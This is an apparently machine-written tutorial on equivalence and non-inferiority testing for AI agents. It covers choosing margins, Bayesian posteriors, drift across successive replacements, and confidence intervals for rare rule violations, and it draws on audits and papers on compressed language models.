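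A two-sided test can detect a fall in B's violation rate but cannot show whether it came from refusals or better compliance. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to count the tasks that B refuses or hands to staff, and also test whether its pass rate is non-inferior. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of models that choose among options given by software, Brom (2026) measures the trade-off by dividing the number of extra cases a system sends to a person by the number of wrong actions it avoids. If B made 18 fewer unconfirmed changes than A but handed 180 more conversations to staff, there would be ten extra reviews for each violation avoided. That is worthwhile only if a violation costs the company more than ten reviews do.

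Two-sided equivalence is also necessary when B stands in for A. An engineer may want to run safety tests on a cheaper, compressed copy of an agent to learn how the original behaves. If the copy breaks the rule much less often than the original, its results will make the original look safer than it is.

### Non-inferiority at 2.5%

Protocols differ on the significance level. Brom tests equivalence with two one-sided tests, each at 5%, which corresponds to a 90% confidence interval, and tests non-inferiority with a single one-sided test at 2.5%, which corresponds to the upper limit of a 95% interval. The 2.5% level matches one side of the usual two-sided test at 5%.

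In the running example, the choice of confidence level makes no difference with a margin of 1 pp, because even the 95% interval ends at +0.96 pp. It does matter with a margin of 0.9 pp. The 90% interval ends at +0.85 pp and fits inside the band, so the agents are equivalent, but the 95% interval extends past the margin, so B fails the non-inferiority test. Under a protocol that uses both levels, B can therefore be "equivalent" to A without being "non-inferior" to it, although equivalence is logically the stronger claim.

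A published result is just as close to the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of a small language model and a GPT-4o mini baseline on a five-point scale. The paper set a margin of 0.25 points, obtained a 90% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.229 and declared the models equivalent. If that interval is symmetric around the estimate, the 95% interval would end at about 0.251, just above the margin. The confidence level belongs in the protocol with the margin, because an evaluator who picks it after seeing the results can choose the verdict.

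### The possible verdicts

An evaluator can test for both a difference and equivalence on the same data, as Singh did. The table uses a band of ±1 pp. The systems count as equivalent if the 90% interval lies entirely within that band, and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Violations by A and B | Tasks per agent | 90% interval (pp) | 95% interval (pp) | Verdict |
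|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 26 | 2,000 | −0.25 to +0.85 | −0.36 to +0.96 | Equivalent, no significant difference |
| 100 and 156 | 10,000 | +0.30 to +0.82 | +0.25 to +0.87 | Equivalent, B significantly worse |
| 25 and 39 | 2,500 | +0.04 to +1.08 | −0.06 to +1.18 | Inconclusive |
| 20 and 40 | 2,000 | +0.37 to +1.63 | +0.25 to +1.75 | B significantly worse, equivalence undecided |
| 20 and 70 | 2,000 | +1.73 to +3.27 | +1.58 to +3.42 | B worse by more than the margin |
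| 20 and 2 | 2,000 | −1.28 to −0.52 | −1.36 to −0.44 | B non-inferior and significantly better, equivalence undecided |

Only the row with 70 violations shows that B is outside the band. In the other rows that do not establish equivalence, the interval includes values both inside and outside the band. Failing an equivalence test does not prove a difference. Schuirmann points out that a further study of the same two products could still establish equivalence. Brom's protocol has a separate verdict, "no difference detected", for intervals that contain zero and meet none of the other conditions.

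*The Organization of Inference* (2026) reports a failed equivalence test. It compared success rates on 40 tasks under two experimental conditions, with a margin of ±10 pp. One estimated difference was −10.00 pp, exactly on the edge of the band, and the equivalence p-value was 0.500. An estimate on the edge always gives this p-value, because it fits a true difference just inside the band as well as one just outside.

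### A significant difference inside the band

With enough runs, almost any difference becomes significant. Suppose A and B each do 200,000 runs, and A breaks the account rule in 2,000 (1.0%) and B in 2,200 (1.1%). The standard error is now 0.032 pp, so the difference of 0.1 pp is 3.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.002). The 90% interval is 0.05 to 0.15 pp, which is well inside both the ±1 pp and ±0.5 pp margins. B almost certainly breaks the rule more often than A, but the two are equivalent under either margin.

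The company should report both findings. B makes about one more unconfirmed account change per 1,000 conversations. A margin of 0.5 pp allows a difference of this size, so if the people who set the margin find the extra violations unacceptable, they set it too wide.

The same combination occurred in NOLLI, a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, tested whether language models solve matched puzzles equally well in both languages. They were comparing two languages within each model, but the statistics are those for comparing two systems. They had set a margin of ±10 pp in advance, and all 12 models in the analysis were equivalent within it. On the 900 puzzles that were identical in both languages, an ordinary McNemar test still found a significant difference for four of the models:

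| Model | English minus Korean | McNemar p-value | Equivalence p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +4.8 pp | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.3 pp | 0.04 | 0.00003 |
| EXAONE-4.0 | −3.2 pp | 0.04 | 0.00001 |
| Gemini 3.1 | +2.4 pp | 0.04 | below 0.00001 |

Choi and colleagues describe these models as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". The evidence that the models differ is weaker than the evidence that they are equivalent. The researchers corrected the equivalence p-values for the 12 models but not the McNemar p-values, and with the same correction none of the four differences would be significant. The equivalence result also depends partly on the wide margin, which is the tolerance they had used to set the puzzles' difficulty levels. In a recalculation from the published accuracies on the full set of 2,400 puzzles per language, ten of the 12 models would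 pass with a margin of ±5 pp and no correction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B would fail because their 90% intervals reach above 7 pp.

### The Bayesian version

Unlike TOST, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A and B are equivalent. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for each agent's violation rate before the test, and updates it with the test data to get a *posterior*. The probability of equivalence is the share of the posterior for the difference in rates that lies inside the tolerance band. The evaluator may declare parity if this probability is, for example, at least 95%.

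A common choice is the uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After c violations in n runs, the posterior for the rate is the distribution

Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1).

In the running example, the posteriors are Beta(21, 1981) for A and Beta(27, 1975) for B. The probability that the true violation rates differ by less than 1 pp is about 98%, and by less than 0.5 pp about 71%. The probability that B's true rate is higher than A's is about 81%.

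Managers tend to ask for these figures, which are more informative than the verdict "inconclusive" for the ±0.5 pp band. Managers can also use them to make a decision. In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, a reply to Berger and Hsu, Lindley (1998) argues that declaring equivalence is a decision, and that weighing gains and losses can give seriously different results from significance tests. Suppose each unconfirmed change costs the company $50 and B saves $200 per 1,000 conversations. On average, the posterior implies three extra violations per 1,000 conversations, which cost $150. The company should then adopt B, even though the test at ±0.5 pp is inconclusive. If each violation cost $100, the extra violations would cost $300 and the company should keep A, even though the agents are equivalent at ±1 pp.

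The posterior probability depends on the prior, and a uniform prior is less neutral than it looks. Before any run, it gives only a 2% probability that the two rates lie within 1 pp of each other. The data outweigh this prior with 2,000 tasks per agent, but not with only a few. If each agent keeps the rule in all of 50 tasks, the posterior probability of a difference below 1 pp is about 40%. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, the same results give a probability of about 78%, but it was already 63% before the first run.

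A posterior probability of 95% also does not guarantee that false parity will occur in at most 5% of windows. Brom uses the uniform prior for a related problem, deciding how confident a model must be before it may act without human review, and says that the result is not a frequentist guarantee. With large windows and a uniform prior, the two methods nearly agree, because the posterior probability that B is worse by at least m is close to the p-value of the test for "too much worse" (28% and 0.28 at a margin of 0.5 pp). They can give different results when windows are small or the prior is informative. The company and a sceptical regulator may also hold different priors, so an evaluator who reports a posterior probability should fix the prior in advance and show the result under a less favourable one.

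## Choosing the tolerance band

The two customer-service agents are equivalent at a margin of ±1 pp, but the same runs are inconclusive at ±0.5 pp. Someone therefore has to decide how many extra violations still count as "the same". The test data cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how much harm violations do and who bears it.

### Band, confidence interval and tolerance interval

A tolerance band is the range of results the company will accept, and the company can set it before either agent has done any tasks. A confidence interval is computed from the data and gives a range of plausible values for the true rate or difference. The similarly named *tolerance interval* is a third kind of range, also computed from data, that contains at least a stated share of individual measurements with a stated confidence.

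Suppose the company measures A in ten separate windows of 2,000 tasks, and the ten violation rates average 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.22 pp. The 95% confidence interval for A's true rate is 0.84% to 1.16%, and more windows would keep narrowing it. The tolerance interval that covers at least 95% of such windows with 95% confidence is about 0.26% to 1.74%, if the rates are roughly normally distributed. More windows would narrow this interval only towards 0.57% to 1.43%, because the rates in single windows vary that much.

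A replacement with a true rate of 1.7% would average 1.7% across windows, whereas A would reach that figure only in a rare window, by chance. An engineer who mistook the tolerance interval for a tolerance band might still accept the replacement because A's windows can reach 1.7%.

### Difference, ratio or odds ratio

So far the margin has been a difference in percentage points. It can also be a ratio, for example that B must break the rule less than twice as often as A. In the running example the ratio of the observed rates is 1.3. Its interval is usually calculated on the logarithm, where the standard error is

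√(1/20 − 1/2,000 + 1/26 − 1/2,000) = 0.296.

The 90% interval for the ratio is therefore exp(ln 1.3 ± 1.645 × 0.296), or 0.80 to 2.11. The data exclude a difference of 1 pp but not a doubling (p = 0.07). These results are compatible, even though adding 1 pp to A's observed rate of 1.0% would double it, because A's true rate is uncertain, as is B's. If the true rates were 0.7% and 1.4%, B would break the rule twice as often as A but be only 0.7 pp worse.

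The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of rates, where a rate r has odds r/(1 − r). For rare violations it is almost the same as the ratio of rates. Here it is 1.30, with a 90% interval of 0.80 to 2.13. For common violations the two measures diverge, as this table of the highest rate that each margin allows B shows:

| A's violation rate | Difference of 1 pp | Ratio of 2 | Odds ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
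| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| 40% | 41.0% | 80.0% | 57.1% |

A margin defined as a difference in violation rates translates directly into extra affected customers, but it becomes very permissive if A's rate is much lower than expected. If A's rate is 0.1%, a margin of 1 percentage point lets B break the rule up to eleven times as often. A ratio adjusts to A's rate, but it is undefined if A has no violations in the window, and a doubling from 0.001% may not matter to anyone. An odds ratio never implies a rate above 100%, but managers may find it hard to interpret.

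A ratio also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. System A keeps the rule in 99.0% of runs and system B in 98.7%, so B has 99.7% of A's compliance. Singh reports that makers of compressed language models often advertise such figures as "99.x% recovery". If B broke the rule in 2% of runs, twice as often as A, its "recovery" would still be 99.0%. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting compliance instead of violations only inverts the ratio.

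The company can require both a difference below 1 pp and a ratio below 2. As in TOST, B would have to pass both tests, so neither needs a stricter significance level. In the running example, B passes the difference test but not the ratio test, so the verdict would be inconclusive.

### Grounds for a margin

Krishnamachari advises evaluators to tie the margin to a substantive criterion, such as a service agreement, an energy budget or a known noise floor, because such a margin is easier to defend than a round number. Several such criteria exist for the account rule, and they give different margins.

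One option is to set the margin at the smallest difference that would change the decision. With the earlier figures of $50 per unconfirmed change and $200 saved per 1,000 conversations, B stops being worthwhile at four extra violations per 1,000, so the margin is 0.4 pp. The weak point is the cost estimate, since at $100 per violation the margin falls to 0.2 pp. The margin also widens as B saves more money. If B saved $1,000 per 1,000 conversations, the margin at $50 per violation would be 2 pp, which would allow B three times A's violation rate. The company would keep the savings while its customers had their accounts changed without consent, so it may also want a limit that does not depend on the savings.

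A company can set the margin by deciding how much expected harm it can accept. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and staff can find and reverse 200 extra unconfirmed changes. The margin is then 200/100,000, or 0.2 percentage points (pp). A margin of 1 pp would allow 1,000 extra changes a month. The company has to redo the calculation when the volume grows, and the calculation treats all violations alike unless the company sets separate limits for severe ones.

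Tighter margins also require more tasks, and halving the margin roughly quadruples the number. By Singh's calculation, showing that a compressed model is equivalent to its original on the MMLU benchmark typically takes 962 questions for a margin of 3 pp, 2,164 for 2 pp and 8,656 for 1 pp. This creates pressure to widen the margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of drug trials, notes that some margins may be relatively wide to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. If the company cannot run the window that a margin of 0.2 pp requires, it should report that it cannot show parity at that margin.

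Variation between reruns of one system shows which differences a window can detect, but it gives no reason to accept them. Basing the margin on it avoids having to estimate harm, and if A differs from itself by 0.6 pp between two windows, a gap of 0.6 pp between A and B seems unremarkable. But this variation depends on the size of the window. With a true rate of 1.0% and fresh tasks each time, two windows of 2,000 tasks will differ by up to about 0.6 pp in 95% of cases. With 200 tasks the figure is about 2 pp, so an evaluator who used it as the margin would get a more lenient test by collecting less data. (Reruns on the same tasks usually vary less.) Random variation also averages out over the months, whereas a true increase of 0.6 pp adds six violations to every 1,000 conversations for as long as B is in service.

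### How drug regulators reason

In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies on how to show that a drug works by comparing it with an existing one, usually because a placebo trial is not possible. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* summarises the principles behind the margins that the FDA and its European counterpart expect. The margin is the narrower of two limits. The first is based on the existing drug's known effect, at least half of which the new drug typically has to preserve. The second is the largest loss of effect that doctors would find clinically acceptable, given any other advantages of the new drug.

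For the account rule, A's effect is its improvement over whatever the company used before. Suppose an earlier agent without a confirmation step broke the rule in 5% of runs, and A reduced the rate by 4 pp, to 1%. A replacement that preserves half of this reduction may have a rate of up to 3%, which gives a margin of 2 pp. If the company considers any loss above 0.5 pp unacceptable, the margin is 0.5 pp instead. For a strict rule, the limit based on A's effect will seldom determine the margin, but it rules out margins so wide that B could lose all of A's improvement. This limit also depends on an old measurement of the earlier agent's rate. If today's customers would have led that agent into violations in only 2% of runs, A's effect is 1 pp and the limit is 0.5 pp.

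The acceptable loss, or margin, remains a judgement even in medicine. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined the margin "vaguely" and "subjectively", and the FDA did not redefine it in the final version. The European Medicines Agency is still revising its rules, and its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is to replace its older guideline on choosing the margin.

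The acceptable loss for the account rule, too, depends on what the company gains from the replacement. If B is not cheaper, faster or better at the task, the company has no reason to accept any additional violations.

### Why the margin comes first

Suppose the company would have chosen a margin of 0.5 pp, and the true violation rates are 1% for A and 1.5% for B. With 2,000 tasks per agent, a non-inferiority test at 0.5 pp passes B about 5% of the time. If the evaluator may widen the margin to 1 pp after an inconclusive result, B passes about 41% of the time. The claim that B is less than 1 pp worse is true, but the company had a reason for its 0.5 pp margin, and a manager who reads only the word "parity" cannot tell that the evaluator widened it.

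In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) disclose that a reviewer suggested their equivalence margin after they had obtained their results. They altered the internal activations of language models along a chosen direction to make unsafe tool calls more or less frequent. They estimated this direction once from the model's own behaviour and once from that of a compressed copy, then compared the effects. In five comparisons across three models, the effects differed by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points (pp). All five passed an equivalence test at the suggested margin of ±7 pp, even with 98% confidence intervals to allow for the number of tests.

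In an appendix, Bonás and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They say they introduced the 7 pp margin after inspecting the main results, and that nobody had independently established it as negligible. In their original analysis of these comparisons, which used a stricter confidence level, the widest interval ran from −7.01 to +3.15 pp, so anyone who knew the results could tell roughly which margins would pass. The margin is also too wide for Ministral-3-8B, where both directions changed the rate of unsafe calls by only 5.6 to 6.9 pp. A direction with no effect would therefore differ from either by less than 7 pp, and the regulators' rule about preserving the existing effect is meant to prevent this.

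Researchers who declare a margin in advance may have to report an inconclusive result. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit of the probabilities that language models assign to their answers, preregistered a margin of 0.015 on the Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts. The paper reports that all three comparisons, on 198 science questions, were inconclusive.

The declaration has to fix the size of the margin, its scale and direction, and the confidence level, since each can change the verdict. It should also give the reason for the margin, so that others can object before the results are in. If the company later finds the margin wrong, it can report the verdict at the original margin and use the new one for the next window. Singh handled such changes with dated amendments to his protocol, noting in each whether he had already seen results when he made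 the decision.

### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

An evaluator can also report the smallest margin that passes the equivalence test instead of fixing one in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this in a study of whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. The study measures the probability that a model's report ranks an altered run above an unaltered one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. Across 11,216 paired trials, the result was about 0.5007, and the equivalence test bounded the difference from chance at less than 0.0015. The paper explains that reporting the tightest margin removes the researcher's choice of margin.

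In the running example, this margin is 0.85 pp. If B had two violations instead of 26, it would be 1.28 pp, because equivalence depends on the limit of the 90% interval farther from zero.

The upper limit is a sound measurement because, over repeated windows, it lies above the true difference about 95% of the time, regardless of the result anyone hoped for. Readers can also judge it against their own tolerances, so a company that can accept an extra 1 pp may adopt B while one that can accept only 0.5 pp may not.

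If a report gives the smallest margin the data support, someone still has to decide whether 0.85 percentage points (pp) is small enough, and now does so knowing the result. This hardly matters for the introspection study. A model that detected alterations only 0.15 pp better than chance would be useless as a monitor of its own computation, so any sensible margin would have been wider. For the account rule, an increase of 0.85 pp would nearly double A's observed rate, and people who want to launch B will judge that more leniently than people who handle complaints. The smallest margin is therefore most useful next to a verdict at a declared margin, as in "inconclusive at 0.5 pp; the smallest margin these data support is 0.85 pp".

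### An audit of published claims

Singh audited published claims that compressed models were equivalent to the originals, and found none that declared a margin in advance. He searched papers on compression methods, official model cards, and documentation from vendors of the software that runs the models. Using a list of trigger words fixed beforehand, he included every claim, in prose or in a table caption, that a compressed model's benchmark quality was equivalent to the original's or negligibly different. This gave 17 claims, seven from method papers, seven from official model cards or blogs, and three from vendor documents. A later check found that one recorded quotation had been put together from a table cell and did not appear in its source, so Singh excluded that claim, which left 16.

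Ten of the 16 described the result only in words, such as "negligible" or "matches". The other six gave a number, but always one measured in the evaluation, such as a recovery percentage. None of the 16 released per-item results for the tasks the claim covered, so no outsider could run an equivalence test on the same data.

Singh then applied his own margin of 2 pp. Five claims gave too little information to assess or used a measure that his method does not cover. Of the other 11, ten came from evaluations with enough items to give an equivalence test an 80% chance of passing if the models were equal. The exception, the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010, but 1,838 would have been enough if the models disagreed slightly less often than Singh assumed. Most of the assessable evaluations were therefore large enough, but they lacked a declared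 margin and the data others would need to check the claim.

The choice of margin also affected the audit. The protocol allowed Singh to use a source's own margin where it stated one, and he at first substituted the largest difference each source had reported, which raised the number of undersized evaluations from one to five. He later withdrew this analysis, returning the count to one, because the reported differences were results and no source had adopted them as limits.

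Singh's paper is a single-author preprint. He used two separate language-model sessions to extract the details of each claim and resolved their disagreements without a second human reviewer. He does not call any of the claims false and considers several very probably correct. He warns against using the 16 sources to estimate how common the problem is.

From the audit he derives a reporting standard of five lines:

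- Declare a margin.
- Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
- Report churn, the share of items on which exactly one of the two models is correct, beside the net difference in accuracy.
- State how many items the evaluation used and how many the margin required.
- Release the result for every item.

The standard is meant for any two models similar enough to be worth comparing, and it would suit the account rule if "correct" were replaced with "kept the rule". The last line is easy to follow, since results for a few thousand items fit in a file of a few megabytes, and it lets readers apply their own margin. But none of the five lines requires a reason for the margin. An evaluator could follow them all and declare a margin of ±2 pp when A's violation rate is 1%, which would let B break the rule three times as often as A.

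### Drift over several replacements

A defensible margin for one replacement can still allow a large decline over several. Suppose the company replaces its agent five times, each new agent is 0.4 pp worse than the last, and the margin is 0.5 pp. Each comparison uses 200,000 runs per agent, and the observed rates equal the true ones:

| Agent | Violation rate | Difference from predecessor | Upper limit of its 90% interval | Difference from A |
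|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | | | |
| B | 1.4% | 0.4 pp | 0.46 pp | 0.4 pp |
| C | 1.8% | 0.4 pp | 0.47 pp | 0.8 pp |
| D | 2.2% | 0.4 pp | 0.47 pp | 1.2 pp |
| E | 2.6% | 0.4 pp | 0.48 pp | 1.6 pp |
| F | 3.0% | 0.4 pp | 0.49 pp | 2.0 pp |

The violation rate can triple over five replacements even if every replacement passes and every verdict is correct. A margin on the ratio would not prevent this, because if each agent may break the rule up to 1.5 times as often as its predecessor, five replacements can multiply the rate by almost 7.6.

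Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials. Similarly, US regulators can clear a medical device because it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may itself have been cleared this way. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one such chain from a system for detecting illicit drugs (1995) through software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders (2005) to a test for the origin of tumours (2008). That chain involved no statistical margin, and the drift was in the devices' purpose rather than in an error rate.

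Frequent updates can degrade a system through false findings of parity, as well as through the small losses that the margin permits. If a team independently tests 20 updates that are all worse than the incumbent by exactly the margin, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team then compares later updates with that worse system. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how repeated testing of this kind can gradually erode the performance of medical software, a problem known as bio-creep. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred frequently under simple approval policies. They also constructed policies that control errors over the whole sequence of updates, for example by limiting the expected number of bad approvals.

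Such policies limit wrong approvals, but every approval in the chain from A to F was correct under the stated margin. A fixed reference limits that kind of drift. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the comparison drug. The company can similarly test every candidate against A, with 0.5 pp as the total allowance for all generations. B would still pass, but C would fail, because the 90% interval for its difference from A runs from 0.74 to 0.86 pp.

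If the agents improve, a fixed reference can allow later agents to lose those gains. Suppose B's violation rate is 0.5%. A later agent with a rate of 1.4% is within 0.5 pp of A, but breaks the rule almost three times as often as B, the agent customers are used to. To protect such gains, the company can require each candidate to be non-inferior to both A and the current incumbent. More comparisons will then be inconclusive, because the candidate has to pass two tests.

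The company may also lose access to A, for instance when a provider retires the underlying model. Comparing a new agent with A's old results is unreliable, because customers, tasks and grading may have changed since. The company can fall back on an absolute ceiling, such as a violation rate of 1.5%, and require the upper confidence limit on every new agent's violation rate to stay below it. This works without running A, but unusually difficult tasks can make a good agent fail, and easy ones can let a bad agent pass.

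## Intervals and sample sizes for rare violations

Checking a violation rate against an absolute ceiling requires an upper confidence limit for each agent. The simple interval, r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), is called the *Wald interval*, and it gives a useless limit when the test runs contain no violations. If an agent keeps the rule in all 300 runs, r is 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Three clean runs would give the same interval, although they can't show that the agent will never break the rule.

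### How often the Wald interval misses

An interval's *coverage* is the share of windows in which it contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Suppose A's true violation rate is 1% and the window has 200 tasks. About 13% of such windows contain no violation, and their interval of 0% to 0% misses the true rate. Coverage is therefore only about 86.5%.

Coverage does not improve steadily with more runs. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculate it for a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage reaches 94.5% at 591 runs and drops to 79.2% at 592, then recovers to 94.8% by 953 runs and drops to 85.2% at 954. The drop at 592 comes from samples with exactly one violation, about 15% of the total. Their interval ends just above 0.5% with 591 runs but just below it with 592, so it no longer contains the true rate.

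Many textbooks permit the Wald interval if the expected numbers of violations and of clean runs are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that even with a very large number of runs, coverage can be as low as 87.5% under the threshold of 5 and 92.6% under the threshold of 10. For a rare violation, the number of runs is therefore a poor guide to whether the interval is safe, and the expected number of violations is a better one.

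### The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The Wald interval fails at zero because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The *Wilson interval* instead considers each possible true rate p and uses the standard error that p would imply, √(p(1 − p)/n). It keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of these standard errors of the observed rate. For c violations in n runs, with r = c/n and z = 1.96, solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

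(c + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(r(1 − r) + z²/(4n)).

With no violations, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), or roughly 3.84/n.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the true rate at which c or fewer violations would occur 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which c or more would occur 2.5% of the time, or zero if c is zero. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

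| Violations | Wald 95% | Wilson 95% | Clopper–Pearson 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 2 in 200 | −0.38% to 2.38% | 0.27% to 3.57% | 0.12% to 3.57% |
| 20 in 2,000 | 0.56% to 1.44% | 0.65% to 1.54% | 0.61% to 1.54% |

The last row shows agent A from the running example. If the company requires the upper limit to be below 1.5%, A passes with the Wald interval and fails with the other two.

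The Wilson interval is less reliable when the true violation rate is very close to zero. Brown and colleagues find that its coverage falls to about 83.8% when the expected number of violations is 0.1765, which in a window of 2,000 tasks means a true rate of about one in 11,000. A single violation then puts the lower limit above the true rate, making the agent look worse than it is. A non-inferiority test depends on the upper limit, which the Wilson interval sets slightly too low. With no violations, its one-sided 95% limit is about 2.7/n, but an agent with a true rate just above that would show no violations 6.7% of the time rather than 5%.

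The Clopper–Pearson interval errs in the other direction, and its coverage can be well above 95%. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. A strict safety rule is a reasonable case for insisting, because an upper limit that is too low can put a bad agent into service, which is worse than the extra runs needed when the limit is too high. For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which at the 95% level adds about two violations and two clean runs to the data and then applies the Wald formula. With 0 violations in 300 runs, its upper limit is 1.57%, higher than either of the others.

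Relying on an observed rate without such a limit can fail often. Brom set confidence thresholds above which a model could decide cases alone, each meant to guarantee a stated accuracy. Thresholds based on observed accuracy failed to meet this guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations. Thresholds from Learn then Test, a procedure that requires a statistical lower bound on accuracy, failed in none. But on newly collected items, thresholds with such bounds failed in two of six cases.

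### The rule of three

For clean records, the exact upper limit has a simple form. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n clean runs, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. This limit is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. The table's limit of 1.22% for 300 runs is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.

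Demonstrating Bhardwaj's suggested minimum compliance of 0.99 takes 299 runs without a violation, or 298 if the evaluator uses a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior. Brom calls the Bayesian calculation the Bayesian success-run bound and uses it to work out how many labelled examples are needed before a threshold can carry any guarantee.

Every violation raises the limit, to about 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. A window with one violation therefore needs about 470 runs to keep the limit below 1%, and a window with two needs about 630.

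In these formulas, n is the number of independent runs, so repeating the same task may add little information. If each of 30 tasks either always or never leads to a violation, ten clean runs of each still leave the upper confidence limit on the violation rate for future customers at almost 10%. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* (2026) accounts for this by using the number of questions as the sample size in its Wilson intervals, even though each model was given every question three times.

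### Two clean records

The Wald interval for a difference between two rates also has zero width when neither system has any recorded violations. *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2011) reports that its coverage in small samples is usually 92% to 94%, and lower for rates below 5%.

Newcombe (1998) proposed combining the Wilson intervals for the two systems. Let r be the observed rate, l and u the Wilson limits, and d the observed difference r_B − r_A. Newcombe's interval for the difference has the limits

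lower: d − √((r_B − l_B)² + (u_A − r_A)²),

upper: d + √((u_B − r_B)² + (r_A − l_A)²).

The upper limit for the difference combines B's upper limit with A's lower one, because the difference is largest when B's true violation rate is higher than observed and A's is lower.

In the running example, Newcombe's 90% interval is −0.26 to +0.88 pp, compared with −0.25 to +0.85 pp for the Wald interval, so A and B remain equivalent at ±1 pp. Newcombe's 95% interval ends at +0.99 pp, so B only just passes a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level with a margin of 1 pp. For the 200-task window with two and six violations, Newcombe's 95% interval is −1.0 to +5.5 pp, wider than the Wald interval of −0.7 to +4.7 pp.

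Suppose that A and B each complete 300 runs without a violation. Both 90% Wilson intervals run from 0% to 0.89%, and Newcombe's interval for the difference is ±0.89 pp, which is too wide to show parity at ±0.5 pp. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.8% has a 9% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation, so B's rate could be 0.8% while A's is close to zero. Each agent needs 539 runs without a violation for Newcombe's interval to fit inside ±0.5 pp.

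The choice of method can change the verdict when counts are small. Fagerland and colleagues cite a trial of epinephrine for cardiac arrest in which 7 of 34 children given a standard dose survived for a day, compared with 1 of 34 given a high dose. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.054, while an exact test that does not treat the total number of survivors as fixed gives 0.028. The protocol should therefore name the method along with the margin, rather than rely on software defaults. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* recommends against the Wald interval for a difference, but notes that one function for comparing proportions provides no other interval.

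### A difference of zero that did not pass

The zero-width problem occurred in a safety study of speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a language model by having a smaller draft model propose text for the larger one to check. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) used TOST with a margin of ±3 pp to test whether the technique changes a model's behaviour on safety and capability questions. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. In the other two, on 285 questions from MMLU and 200 from ARC-Challenge, the model scored 100% both with and without the technique.

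The observed difference in these two comparisons was exactly zero, yet neither counted as a pass. Each TOST statistic divides by the standard error, which was zero under the Wald formula, so the outcome depended on how the software handled division by zero. Different software could have passed both comparisons at any margin. Kadadekar flagged them as edge cases instead of counting them as failures. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, Newcombe's 90% intervals are ±0.94 pp for MMLU and ±1.33 pp for ARC-Challenge, so both comparisons pass at ±3 pp. With fewer than 88 questions, a comparison would fail at that margin by this method even if both systems answered every question correctly.

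One of the study's reported passes is harder to accept. When Kadadekar changed the number format the models computed in, one safety score on jailbreak prompts rose by 2.7 pp, which the paper lists as equivalent within ±3 pp. The 90% interval could end below 3 pp only if the standard error were under 0.18 pp. That would take about 8,000 prompts even if every changed answer went in the same direction, and the test set has 120 jailbreak prompts.

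### The case against normal approximations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should stop using normal approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Such tests are common because good questions are expensive to write. MLE-bench, for example, has only 75 machine-learning competitions. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, the Wald intervals, which rely on the normal approximation, extended beyond 0% or 100% for some models and had zero width for others.

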